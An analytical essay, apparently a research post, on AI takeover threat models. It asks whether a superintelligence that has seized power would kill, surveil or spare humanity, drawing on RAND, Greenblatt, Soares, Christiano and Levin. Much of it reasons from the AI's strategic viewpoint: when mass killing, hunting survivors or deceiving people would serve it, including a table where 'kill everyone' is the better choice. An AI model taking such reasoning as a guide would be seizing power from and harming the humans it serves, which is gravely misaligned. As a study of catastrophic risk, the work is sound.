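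A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the original 82,000 to about one person if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. In practice, the mistakes would probably be related. Both tests might, for the same reason, flag someone who writes thrillers about destroying the world's computers.

The error rate matters less if the response is mild and reversible. An agent that questioned 82,000 people or delayed their orders for laboratory equipment could apologise to the harmless ones, or at least leave them alone afterwards. It could also use a much more sensitive test to miss fewer real threats. Such a test might flag one harmless person in a thousand, or 8.2 million people, and the agent could keep everyone flagged away from dangerous equipment. Bostrom mentions a similar policy as a milder alternative to locking up suspects. If the agent instead killed the people it flagged,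 it couldn't correct a mistake when later evidence showed that someone had been harmless.

Whether the agent can stop people in time depends on how long their plans take and how far away its machines are. In November 2017, more than 2,000 teachers from over twenty Chinese provinces reached Beijing to petition the education ministry, although the authorities had been monitoring their messages and had intercepted many other teachers. Deng and colleagues conclude that surveillance may have made the petition smaller but did not prevent it. Local officials also sometimes hide serious protests from their superiors, a problem a superintelligence using its own machines might not have.

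A superintelligence might not survive a successful attack, so it would need to intervene before one succeeded. Computation could help it plan its response and cut off power or lock doors remotely, but a drone 50 kilometres away flying at 100 kilometres an hour would still take half an hour to arrive. That delay would leave time to stop people from building a factory, but the drone would arrive too late to stop someone from pressing a button.

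### Catching every plot

Soares objects that monitoring would have to keep working for as long as clever people wanted to defeat it. Even a very low failure rate might not be enough. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to build a rival superintelligence, and the agent misses one attempt in a million. The chance that it catches every attempt is 99.9 percent over one year, but only 37 percent over a thousand years.

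This treats each attempt as a single event that the agent either notices or doesn't. But building a rival would take months of recruiting people and getting equipment and electricity, and the agent could notice at any point. If there were ten stages and the agent had an independent 90% chance of catching a plot at each, it would miss only one plot in ten billion. The stages wouldn't be independent, because plotters who had found a blind spot would keep using it, but they would still have to stay hidden through every stage.

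The agent would also learn from every plot it caught, while the remaining plotters might never find out how the others were caught. Soares is right that monitoring must be extremely reliable, but it wouldn't necessarily become harder over time.

### Watching chips instead of people

An agent that disarmed people by seizing their computing hardware would not have to watch them so closely. With current methods, building a superintelligence would take large numbers of specialised chips, a lot of electricity, and factories that few companies can run. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s draw about 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

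A more difficult kind of hardware control would let rival countries check each other's AI computing without revealing their secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to do this. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They expect that countries could eventually verify rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips, but in 2025 many of the technologies still had to be built or tested.

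A superintelligence would have an easier job in some ways, because it wouldn't have to protect anyone's trade secrets or let people keep using the chips. It could count the chips, remove them and destroy the machines that make them.

MIRI itself has proposed that humans use this kind of control to prevent superintelligence. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and limit how much computation developers use to train AI. If governments could make this work, a superintelligence that controlled the world should be able to do it better. That weakens the argument that killing everyone would be easier than preventing a rival. But the proposal also restricts research, partly because better algorithms could let people do more with fewer chips. Enforcing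 those restrictions would mean watching researchers as well as hardware.

The main weakness of hardware control is that better algorithms need fewer chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for ten years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 33,000. A project that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need three at the end, which together would draw about as much power as a kettle.

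That trend comes from a period when many researchers were running experiments on more and more chips. People working in secret with old computers would probably make much slower progress. The estimate also ranged widely, from five to fourteen months per halving. At fourteen months, ten years would reduce the requirement by a factor of about 380, so the same project would still need more than 260 chips. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that intelligence doesn't inherently need a data centre. An agent that wanted to be safe for centuries couldn't rely on a fixed limit on cluster size.

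A superintelligence could instead remove people's ability to make advanced chips. Existing computers would wear out, and better algorithms would help people only while they had working computers to run them on. Rebuilding the industry would take specialised machines, very pure materials and thousands of skilled workers, all of which would be much easier to notice than a conversation.

A hidden copy of an existing AI would be harder to deal with, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a single hard drive and could run on about 13 H100s, which is below the limit in MIRI's proposal. The agent might never find the drive, so it would have to find enough of the chips to keep the copy from running, or keep watching the people who might have them until the last usable chips stopped working.

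## How cheap killing everyone would be, and when

People are in most danger if an AI can kill everyone with almost no effort, so it matters whether one ever could. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI could kill everyone at all. It starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The researchers then looked for a scenario that would disprove this.

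They counted only the death of everyone, not the collapse of civilisation or the death of nearly everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they also asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's conclusions on whether AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate. The researchers found no plausible way for AI to do it with nuclear weapons. They couldn't tell whether pathogens were a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out. Geoengineering could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, but it was unclear what AI would add to that threat. Vermeer calls all three scenarios "immensely challenging" for an AI to carry out.

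According to the researchers, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade or deceive people into helping without being caught, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer thinks an attempt would fail if any of these four conditions were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met them all, perhaps by accident.

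Most of these difficulties apply to an AI working in secret while people still run the world. An AI that had already taken over would control the physical systems and have much less need to hide or persuade. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence that killing everyone would be hard before a takeover, but weak evidence that it would be hard afterwards.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, makes a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Conquerors seldom win by killing everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the Germans bombed Rotterdam and killed 1,150 people, so about one death per 8,000 inhabitants was enough. An AI could likewise take control with relatively few deaths, and then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". It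 might not need much force, because it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them to do things.

The nonprofit also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known technologies. This objection is fair, but it makes the dispute hard to settle, because nobody can estimate the resources needed for a method nobody has thought of.

One commenter replies that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should have named one that RAND missed. The commenter adds that losing control to an AI wouldn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone, and objects that the rebuttal answers a question about extinction with an argument about control. A defender of the rebuttal responds that whoever controls a population can do what they want with it, as past genocides carried out with simple technology show. The defender also says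 that an AI that had won wouldn't need to hurry, because it could have billions of years.

The defender seems right that control would make extinction much easier, even if it didn't improve any particular weapon. But the Dutch example leaves out the people who died in the fighting before the bombing, and, more importantly, the Dutch surrendered because they expected most of their people to live. Few people would surrender to an attacker they knew would kill them anyway, though an AI could still get them to surrender by lying about its plans. But if so few deaths could make a whole country stop fighting, the AI could also protect itself much more easily than by killing everyone.

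If an AI has billions of years in which to kill everyone, its security motive for doing so is also weaker. If it could safely leave people alive for a thousand years, they couldn't be much of a threat. It might still kill them to use the Earth for something else.

AI has improved a great deal since RAND's report, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, which make RAND's requirement for deception look easier to meet than it did in 2025. They provide little evidence about whether an AI could keep power stations and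 factories running without people.

One of RAND's three researchers has since worked on the loss of control. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that governments and organisations track how many humans remain in the groups that can settle a decision. They also want each organisation to check whether it could put people back in charge, which would require keeping staff who still knew how to do the work. If people lost control gradually, an AI might end up running the world without killing anyone.

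### The last survivors

Killing everyone is a very different task from killing most people. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require killing virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where humans live, and leaving any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat in time.

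In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. She estimates that 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the population falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. Survivors would probably live in scattered groups, so a drought or epidemic that killed one group would leave most of the others untouched.

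She illustrates this with eight million survivors, assuming that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out and that the groups' fates are independent:

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The independence assumption is reasonable for droughts but not for an enemy looking for survivors. An AI that had learned how to find one group could use the same method on the next. Even so, with 800 groups, it would need a 99.99 percent chance of eliminating each one to have a 92 percent chance of eliminating them all.

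Soares objects that an AI relying on surveillance would have to catch every serious plot. Similarly, an AI that wanted everyone dead would have to find every group of survivors. It could keep looking for as long as it liked, and most of the people it missed would be unable to hurt it, whereas a single missed plot could be fatal. But it would eventually have to do the searching that indiscriminate violence normally makes unnecessary.

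Some people are already in places that would be hard to reach. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) lists government bunkers, private shelters, submarine crews who can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and over a hundred largely uncontacted peoples. He thinks it would be very hard for most catastrophes to kill all the uncontacted peoples at once. But he expects, without giving an argument, that a runaway AI would have "little trouble destroying any survivors". This is much easier to believe of an AI with sensors and machines everywhere than of one still fighting for control.

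The partisans' Greek helpers expected attacks and slept outside their villages. The people most likely to escape an AI would likewise be those with reason to expect an attack, such as soldiers, officials with bunkers, and anyone who understood AI well. A few thousand of them might be more dangerous than a few million people chosen at random, and they would have no reason left to hold back.

An early attack could also damage the AI's ability to find survivors. Much of what governments know about where people are comes from phones, payments, cameras and informers, which depend on a working society. If an AI killed most people before it had its own sensors and power supply, it might lose most of its information just when it needed to find the rest. It would then have an identification problem that it didn't have before.

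An AI might not bother to kill the most remote survivors. Forecasters in a tournament on existential risk made this argument, and *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the website AISafety.info, responds to them. It accepts that people in remote places might pose no threat, at least until they started to rebuild civilisation. An AI could watch for rebuilding fairly easily, since power stations are hard to hide. If security were the AI's only motive, its best policy might therefore be to kill most people and leave the harmless ones alone.

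AISafety.info still expects the remaining people to die when the AI's industry makes the Earth uninhabitable, unless the AI cares at least slightly about people. People in bunkers and forests would then die without the AI having to find them.

RAND's researchers concluded that extinction wasn't plausible unless someone intended it, but they were considering particular technologies in something like today's world, where people would notice and resist an attempt to ruin the planet. AISafety.info assumes instead that the AI already has uncontested control. Both could be right, in which case killing the last survivors would be very hard for an AI that was still fighting people, but an AI that had won might kill them as a side effect.

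### While the AI still needs people

An AI that killed everyone today would lose its electricity. *The AI Apocalypse Myth* argues that AIs can exist only while humans do, so only "suicidal" AIs would try to exterminate humanity, and most other AIs would fight them. According to The Sociable, RAND's researchers similarly concluded that, with present technology, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

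This protection lasts only until robots can do all the work, including mining materials and building and repairing other robots. V would start out very large because it included nearly everything the AI hoped to achieve, but it could fall to almost nothing within a few years if the AI was in charge of replacing its own workers. The argument also assumes that the AI has a future to protect. If people were about to shut it down for good, it would lose much less by destroying the power grid.

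The number of people an AI would need in the meantime is hard to estimate. Rodriguez reports second-hand that some resilience experts hypothesize the economy would collapse if 40 percent or more of people died or stopped working. But she thinks at least some regions would keep food, water and power going even if half the world's population died in a pandemic that damaged nothing else.

An AI might need advanced chips, which depend on specialised suppliers in many countries, and losing a few of those suppliers could stop production. Such an AI would therefore have reason to avoid mass killing even if it could identify most of the workers it wanted to keep. Those workers also have families, need food and medicine, and would be unlikely to keep working normally while the AI killed everyone else.

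A failed attempt to kill everyone would be worse for the AI than no attempt. It would give nearly everyone the same enemy, including people who might have doubted that the AI was dangerous and governments that might have disagreed about what to do. They would then have a good reason to destroy data centres, even if they suffered greatly as a result. Levin's argument that people facing extermination would resist desperately is strongest here, because the AI would still depend on equipment that they could reach.

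It is therefore misleading to consider only the resources needed for the killing itself. If an AI still needed people, F could be tiny while r_b and V were enormous.

### Which becomes easy first

An AI in the middle of a takeover might find mass killing useful before it could watch everyone. According to Redwood Research, killing could make the takeover more likely to succeed and help the AI keep power afterwards. A dominant AI could both watch and kill, but it would have less to fear from people. Whether people survived could therefore depend on which ability the AI acquired first.

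The table shows this with invented numbers. Each is a percentage of everything the AI stands to gain, and V here is almost entirely the value of human labour. The resources used to watch and kill people are small enough to ignore.

| Situation | Risk from sparing people for a year | Risk from trying to kill everyone | V | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is easy | 20% | 30% | 50% | Spare people |
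| Only killing is easy | 5% | 1% | 0 | Kill everyone |
| Only watching is easy | 0.0001% | 10% | 0 | Spare people |
| Both are easy | 0.000001% | 0.000001% | 0 | Nearly a tie |

Suppose two AIs start in the first row and would eventually reach the last. If watching people becomes easy first for one of them, it passes through the third row, where it has little to fear from people and attacking them would be very risky. By the time killing is easy too, security no longer gives it much reason to kill anyone. Whether people survive then depends on small things, such as the resources needed to keep them alive and any slight regard the AI has for them.

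If killing everyone becomes easy before watching everyone does, the AI reaches the situation in the second row and kills people then. It may learn to watch everyone a year later, but by then they are all dead. An AI that gained the two abilities in the opposite order could end up with the same abilities and goals, but humanity would have survived.

An AI that couldn't watch everyone would also struggle to find the last survivors, so "only killing is easy" needs some qualification. The 1 percent risk has to include what those survivors might do. If they were skilled, well hidden and desperate enough to raise the risk above 5 percent, the AI would do better to leave people alone. It might instead kill a very large number of people to win the conflict, without trying to kill everyone.

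The time between the AI becoming able to kill everyone and becoming able to watch everyone also matters. If sparing people carries a 5 percent annual risk for the AI, sparing them for a month carries a risk of about 0.4 percent, which is less than the 1 percent risk of attacking them. With these numbers, the AI would wait if it expected to be able to watch everyone within about ten weeks, and attack otherwise. A very fast takeover could therefore be safer for people than a slow one in this respect, provided that the AI could build its surveillance as quickly as everything else.

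An AI would probably become able to take eight billion people apart for materials at about the same time as it became able to monitor them. Taking them apart would require an enormous number of capable machines, and the AI could probably use the same machines to make sensors or guard chip factories. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* says that taking people apart sounds much easier than monitoring them, which suggests instead that killing would come first. The more worrying possibility is that an AI would use cruder means. Governments already have weapons that could kill a large part of humanity, and an AI might get control of some of them long before it had an industry of its own.

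Some kinds of surveillance, such as reading messages and tracking advanced chips, are also available early. An AI that governments and companies had gradually put in charge could inherit these systems and the people who ran them. It might then be able to watch most of the dangerous activity in the world before it could survive without human workers.

An AI that fought its way to power would find it harder to watch people than one that took over gradually. The war would wreck networks and power supplies, drive people into hiding, and give them strong reason to build a rival. It would also give the AI an early reason to use whatever weapons it had. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at around 50 percent rather than 99 percent. A violent takeover seems much more likely than a gradual one to lead the AI to kill that many people out of fear of what they might do.

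## What keeping people alive would cost, and what might pay for it

An AI that no longer feared people would still have to give something up to keep them alive. Christiano put this at between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, and Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, put it at well under a billionth. Both think the AI would lose far more by delaying its industrial expansion than by giving up the food, energy or land that people used.

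### Why a short delay is the main cost

Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a person runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone's bodies. That is about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output.

An AI would lose more by delaying because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Each year, some distant galaxies move beyond the reach of even a ship travelling at the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that about three slip away each year. The reachable region shrinks by roughly one part in five billion of its volume each year, so an AI that started expanding a year late would permanently lose that share.

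The table compares these losses, using Ord's estimate of all the starlight in the reachable region for the first two rows.

| What the AI gives up | Share of everything it could reach |
|---|---|
| Power for every human body | 1 in 5 × 10³⁴ |
| The whole Sun | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| Two days | About 1 in a trillion |
| One month | About 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | About 1 in 5 billion |
| Five years | About 1 in a billion |

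A month's delay would lose the AI more than a billion times as much as leaving people the entire Sun would. Christiano's range corresponds to a delay of two days to five years, so his figures and Greenblatt's are both consistent with the cosmology. Ord finds that the proportion lost hardly depends on the ships' speed. The result assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which most cosmologists expect but haven't confirmed.

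Yudkowsky calculates that leaving Earth its sunlight would take about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. This is close to the fraction lost to a two-year delay, but the match is a coincidence. The Sun's light would matter to an AI that never left the solar system, but Earth's share of it would be a negligible part of the resources of an AI with billions of galaxies.

Greenblatt estimates the delay for two ways of keeping people alive. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, stop doing anything lethal while it moved people into them, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month. Keeping the Earth livable, by doing more of the early growth in space, would delay it longer, but he expects less than three years and probably less than one. Even a three-year delay would lose the AI only about six ten-billionths of the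 resources it could otherwise reach.

The true delay could also be zero, if the AI could move people into shelters while it was still testing its ships. Ord argues that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the ships just one part in five billion faster, or the whole project that much more likely to succeed, so an AI might spend years on testing before launching any.

An impatient AI would lose much more from a delay, but Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An AI that cared mainly about the next few years would gain less from ruling the universe later and would have more reason to accept a deal from people now.

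### Three causes of death

Greenblatt thinks people could die in an AI takeover for three main reasons:

- **Takeover and holding power.** Killing many people might help the AI win, or help it stay in power afterwards. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill a lot of people along the way.
- **Industrial expansion.** The AI's factories might boil the oceans or use up the biosphere, and the AI might not care enough to protect people from this.
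- **An active wish to kill.** Training might leave an AI with some specific desire about humans, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. Greenblatt counts that as death. He thinks such desires are unlikely to last, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the people now alive.

The difficulty of telling threats from non-threats matters only if the AI would kill because it fears some people. It might then kill a great many because it couldn't find the dangerous ones, and better information could save the rest. An AI trying to protect people from its factories would need to know where the people were, but not what any of them had done. And an AI that wanted to rewire everyone's brain would do it to harmless people too.

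Knowing who is a threat wouldn't prevent every death in a takeover. An AI might provoke a nuclear war to break the governments opposing it, and it wouldn't be choosing who died.

Greenblatt also argues that an extremely small motive could stop the AI from letting people die as it expands, but would probably do little to stop it from killing them for security. Suppose an AI values people's survival at a millionth of everything it could have. That is about 60,000 times what it would lose from a month's delay, so it builds the shelters. But if killing most people would raise its chance of winning from 90 to 91 percent, sparing them would mean giving up a hundredth of everything, which is 10,000 times what they are worth to it. The same AI might kill billions of people during the takeover and then look after the survivors.

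Killing fewer people might sometimes help an AI win, for example by keeping human allies on its side for a while. Greenblatt was also moderately persuaded by the argument that coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. One commenter objects that coup leaders want a population to rule over, which an AI wouldn't, and that foreign governments punish mass murder with sanctions. Greenblatt answers that a government funded by minerals needs very few of its citizens. But it still needs foreign buyers, and an AI that controlled the world would need neither citizens nor buyers. Coups are therefore better evidence about how few deaths seizing power can require than about what an AI would do afterwards.

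### From guesses to 25 and 50 percent

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction and kill about 50 percent of people on average. He calls his notes low-effort, and nearly every input is a guess, but readers can recompute the totals from them.

He starts with the industrial expansion and guesses that the AI has an 85 percent chance of having at least a small motive to keep people alive. He then guesses a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against other AIs, or never acts on it. Multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent gives 68 percent, which he rounds to 70.

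He also guesses a 30 percent chance that the AI cares much more, enough to devote over a thousandth of its resources to people. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15. The chance that people are safe from the expansion is then 85 percent of 85 percent, or about 72 percent. That leaves a 28 percent risk, which he reduces to 25 because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

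He guesses that everyone dies in 15 of those 25 percentage points. He estimates that the expansion kills about 30 percent of humanity on average, with 15 points of that coming from extinction, 7 from other cases in which most people die, and about 7 from cases in which fewer people die.

He guesses an 8 percent chance of many deaths from an active wish to kill, including a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the expansion hasn't killed everyone, he guesses that the takeover itself kills 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction.

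| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Average share killed otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 16% |
| Active wish to kill | 4% | About 3% |
| Takeover and holding power | 5% | About 21% |
| All three | About 22% | About 36% |

The first three figures in the middle column are Greenblatt's guesses. Those in the right-hand column follow from his other guesses, if "many deaths" from an active wish to kill means that about 70 percent of people die. The figures in the bottom row come from multiplying the chances of surviving each cause, which assumes that the causes are independent. They are close to his 25 and 35 percent, and they imply that about 50 percent of people die on average.

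The arithmetic therefore works, but the guesses it relies on may still be wrong. The loss from each year's delay is the only input based on any measurement.

On Greenblatt's guesses, an AI that could tell every threat from every non-threat would lower the chance of extinction only from about 22 to 18 percent, and the average share of people killed from about 50 to 34 percent, even if this prevented all the deaths in the "takeover" row. That would still save well over a billion people on average, but it is an upper limit, since some takeover deaths have nothing to do with finding threats.

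In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that the expansion would kill most people, or do something equally bad to them, from 25 to about 35 percent.

### What could make people worth keeping

The 85 percent chance that the AI has a small motive to keep people alive affects the result most. That motive could come from the AI's own preferences, from someone else who offered it something in return for sparing them, or from some use it had for them.

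#### Slight care

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods most of them don't believe in. They also care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, so Christiano finds it odd to be confident that AIs will care millions of times less.

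He doesn't think evolution was especially likely to produce kindness. AIs learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for seeming kind. If an AI ends up with a large and messy collection of preferences, there are also many chances for one of them to be kind.

Soares doubts that people care in the way Christiano describes. He says he might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise want to improve people into something they would hate. Christiano replies that if the creatures you are helping really dislike the help, the normal reaction is to try something else. The exchange made Soares think it slightly more likely that an AI would warp people instead of killing them.

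In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. Most of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them. An AI that liked having people around would spare them too, but he considers building such an AI an unsolved alignment problem.

Christiano's argument is a good reason not to be certain that AIs won't care. But he extrapolates from a single species, and he uses the argument to defend odds of around 50 percent, not 85.

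#### Trade with others who care

Greenblatt gets to 85 percent partly by counting what others might give an AI in return for keeping people alive. An AI spreading through space might meet aliens who wanted humanity to survive. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two agents that never communicate each do some of what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same.

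In an example from Christiano, humans who had kept control of their future somewhere else could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that treated people well. A real AI couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Sparing people might then be sensible, since the AI would lose so little by doing so if it wasn't in a simulation.

In his comments, Greenblatt estimates a 35 percent chance that the AI itself would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people. He also estimates a 75 percent chance that trade would give it enough reason to, assuming it cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for something else. If those conditions held and the two reasons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 percent, close to his original 85. But he accepts that they are related, so the combined chance should be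 lower. For instance, if humans elsewhere wouldn't give up resources to save other humans, that would also be evidence against kindness in AIs.

Soares objects that the buyer would have to offer something the AI wanted, and could buy countless other things with it instead. Another commenter argues that an AI unsure who its buyers were might prefer to scan everyone's brain and store the scans. It could sell these to the widest range of buyers, including some merely curious about humans, and could rebuild people later if anyone asked. Greenblatt replies that keeping people physically alive would take few more resources than scanning them, and that buyers who cared about people would also care about what those people wanted. This seems right for generous buyers, but an AI that hadn't yet met any buyers would have to guess what they were like.

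A commenter on Redwood Research's site accepts Greenblatt's reasoning but puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The commenter gives about 1 percent to preferences from training, 1 percent to acausal trade with surviving humans elsewhere, and 5 to 10 percent to the various kinds of trade with aliens. These add up to 7 to 12 percent, slightly less than the stated total. The commenter mainly objects that care precise enough to survive in a superintelligence would require alignment to have gone very well, in which case the AI probably wouldn't have taken over.

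If we replace Greenblatt's 85 percent with 12.5 percent, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls to about 10 percent. The expansion would then kill most people in about nine out of ten takeovers, before allowing for AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

#### Usefulness and information

A superintelligence might also gain enough from trading with people to make up for the resources that keep them alive. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades 15 for 30 buns, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

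This shows that people could still sell something to a superintelligence. But the calculation assumes Sylvania exists, and Freedonia might gain much more than an hour by taking Sylvania's land. A superintelligence would compare what people produced with what it could produce itself from the same sunlight and materials. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of feeding them.

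An AI that still needed human workers or allies might promise not to kill people in return for their help, and might keep the promise if it wanted others to trust it later. The promise could protect people after they were no longer useful, but perhaps only those who had helped.

The AI might keep people alive to study them, for example to learn how evolved minds work before it met aliens. This probably wouldn't save all eight billion people, because the AI could learn most of the same things from a much smaller group or a set of brain scans.

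### Slight care and a slight share

One objection to Greenblatt is that an AI could care slightly about people without devoting a slight share of its resources to them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI might slightly prefer that people survive and still choose one more galaxy instead.

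Greenblatt replies that this is a slight preference, whereas by slight care he means that the AI would actually give up a billionth of its resources for people, even after learning how much that billionth could achieve. Many humans seem to care in this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The objector answers that this describes people well, but not an AI that developers have trained to maximise rewards.

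At three galaxies a year, a month's delay would lose the AI a quarter of a galaxy. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is about 25 billion stars, or three for every person alive. An AI that valued every additional star equally would wait a month only if it valued the average person more than three stars.

The commenter who gave 10 to 15 percent illustrates slight care with an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star. It would lose about eight billion units by killing everyone, which is the value of eight million stars. At Ord's rate, a delay of about a quarter of an hour would lose it that many stars. The commenter concludes that the AI might slow its expansion to spare people, but it would kill everyone to avoid a month's delay, even though it cares about them.

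Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that humanity shouldn't rush to settle space, because "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters." That makes sense when waiting improves the chance of success, since even a small improvement applies to every galaxy at once. But the value of eight billion people doesn't grow with the number of galaxies, unless the AI sets aside a fixed share of whatever it has. Greenblatt's estimate depends on AIs often wanting to set aside such a share, and neither he nor his critics have much evidence about how often they would.

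### Would people let it happen?

In 2026, Levin published a critique of Greenblatt's estimates. He expects a superintelligence either to kill very few people or to kill nearly everyone:

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people left in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| More than 1% but fewer than 99% of people killed | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% of people killed | 63% |

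His main reason is that he expects people to resist desperately when they see that the AI's industry is about to kill them. He thinks billions would die merely as a side effect only if the AI had an oddly precise level of concern, enough to take power without killing people but not enough to mind killing billions of them afterwards.

He adds that societies often limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, and then suffer far more at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

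The argument about resistance matters most here because resistance would turn deaths from expansion into deaths from conflict. If everyone expected to die, everyone would have a reason to fight, and knowing who had been harmless before would no longer help the AI. Kalyvas describes the same thing in villages where staying at home had become as dangerous as joining the rebels. A tiny motive to spare people would then probably not be enough, since the AI would be killing them for its own security.

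But people would resist only if they expected to die and still had the means to fight. An AI that cared slightly about them could tell them about the shelters first. The airliner comparison is weaker, because a crash doesn't depend on what anybody wants. The collapse of society's defences also doesn't necessarily mean extinction, since the last survivors would be hard to find.

Levin calculates from his estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. Counting everyone as dead in the first outcome, half in the second and nobody in the third gives average deaths of 33 percent across all three. To get 89 percent, he has to divide that by 37 percent, the combined chance of the first two outcomes, which assumes that the third outcome, with its 63 percent chance, never involves a takeover. The result would be about 79 percent if the second outcome killed close to 1 percent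 of people on average instead of half, and nearly 100 percent if it killed close to 99 percent.

Much of the 63 percent presumably consists of superintelligences that are aligned or under human control, but some of it could be AIs that take over and kill hardly anyone, the possibility Greenblatt takes seriously. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 points, average deaths given a takeover would fall to about 70 percent. At 29 points, the average would be 50 percent, the same as Greenblatt's. Levin doesn't say how many points they account for, so much of his disagreement with Greenblatt could be about how often an AI would manage to take over without a fight.
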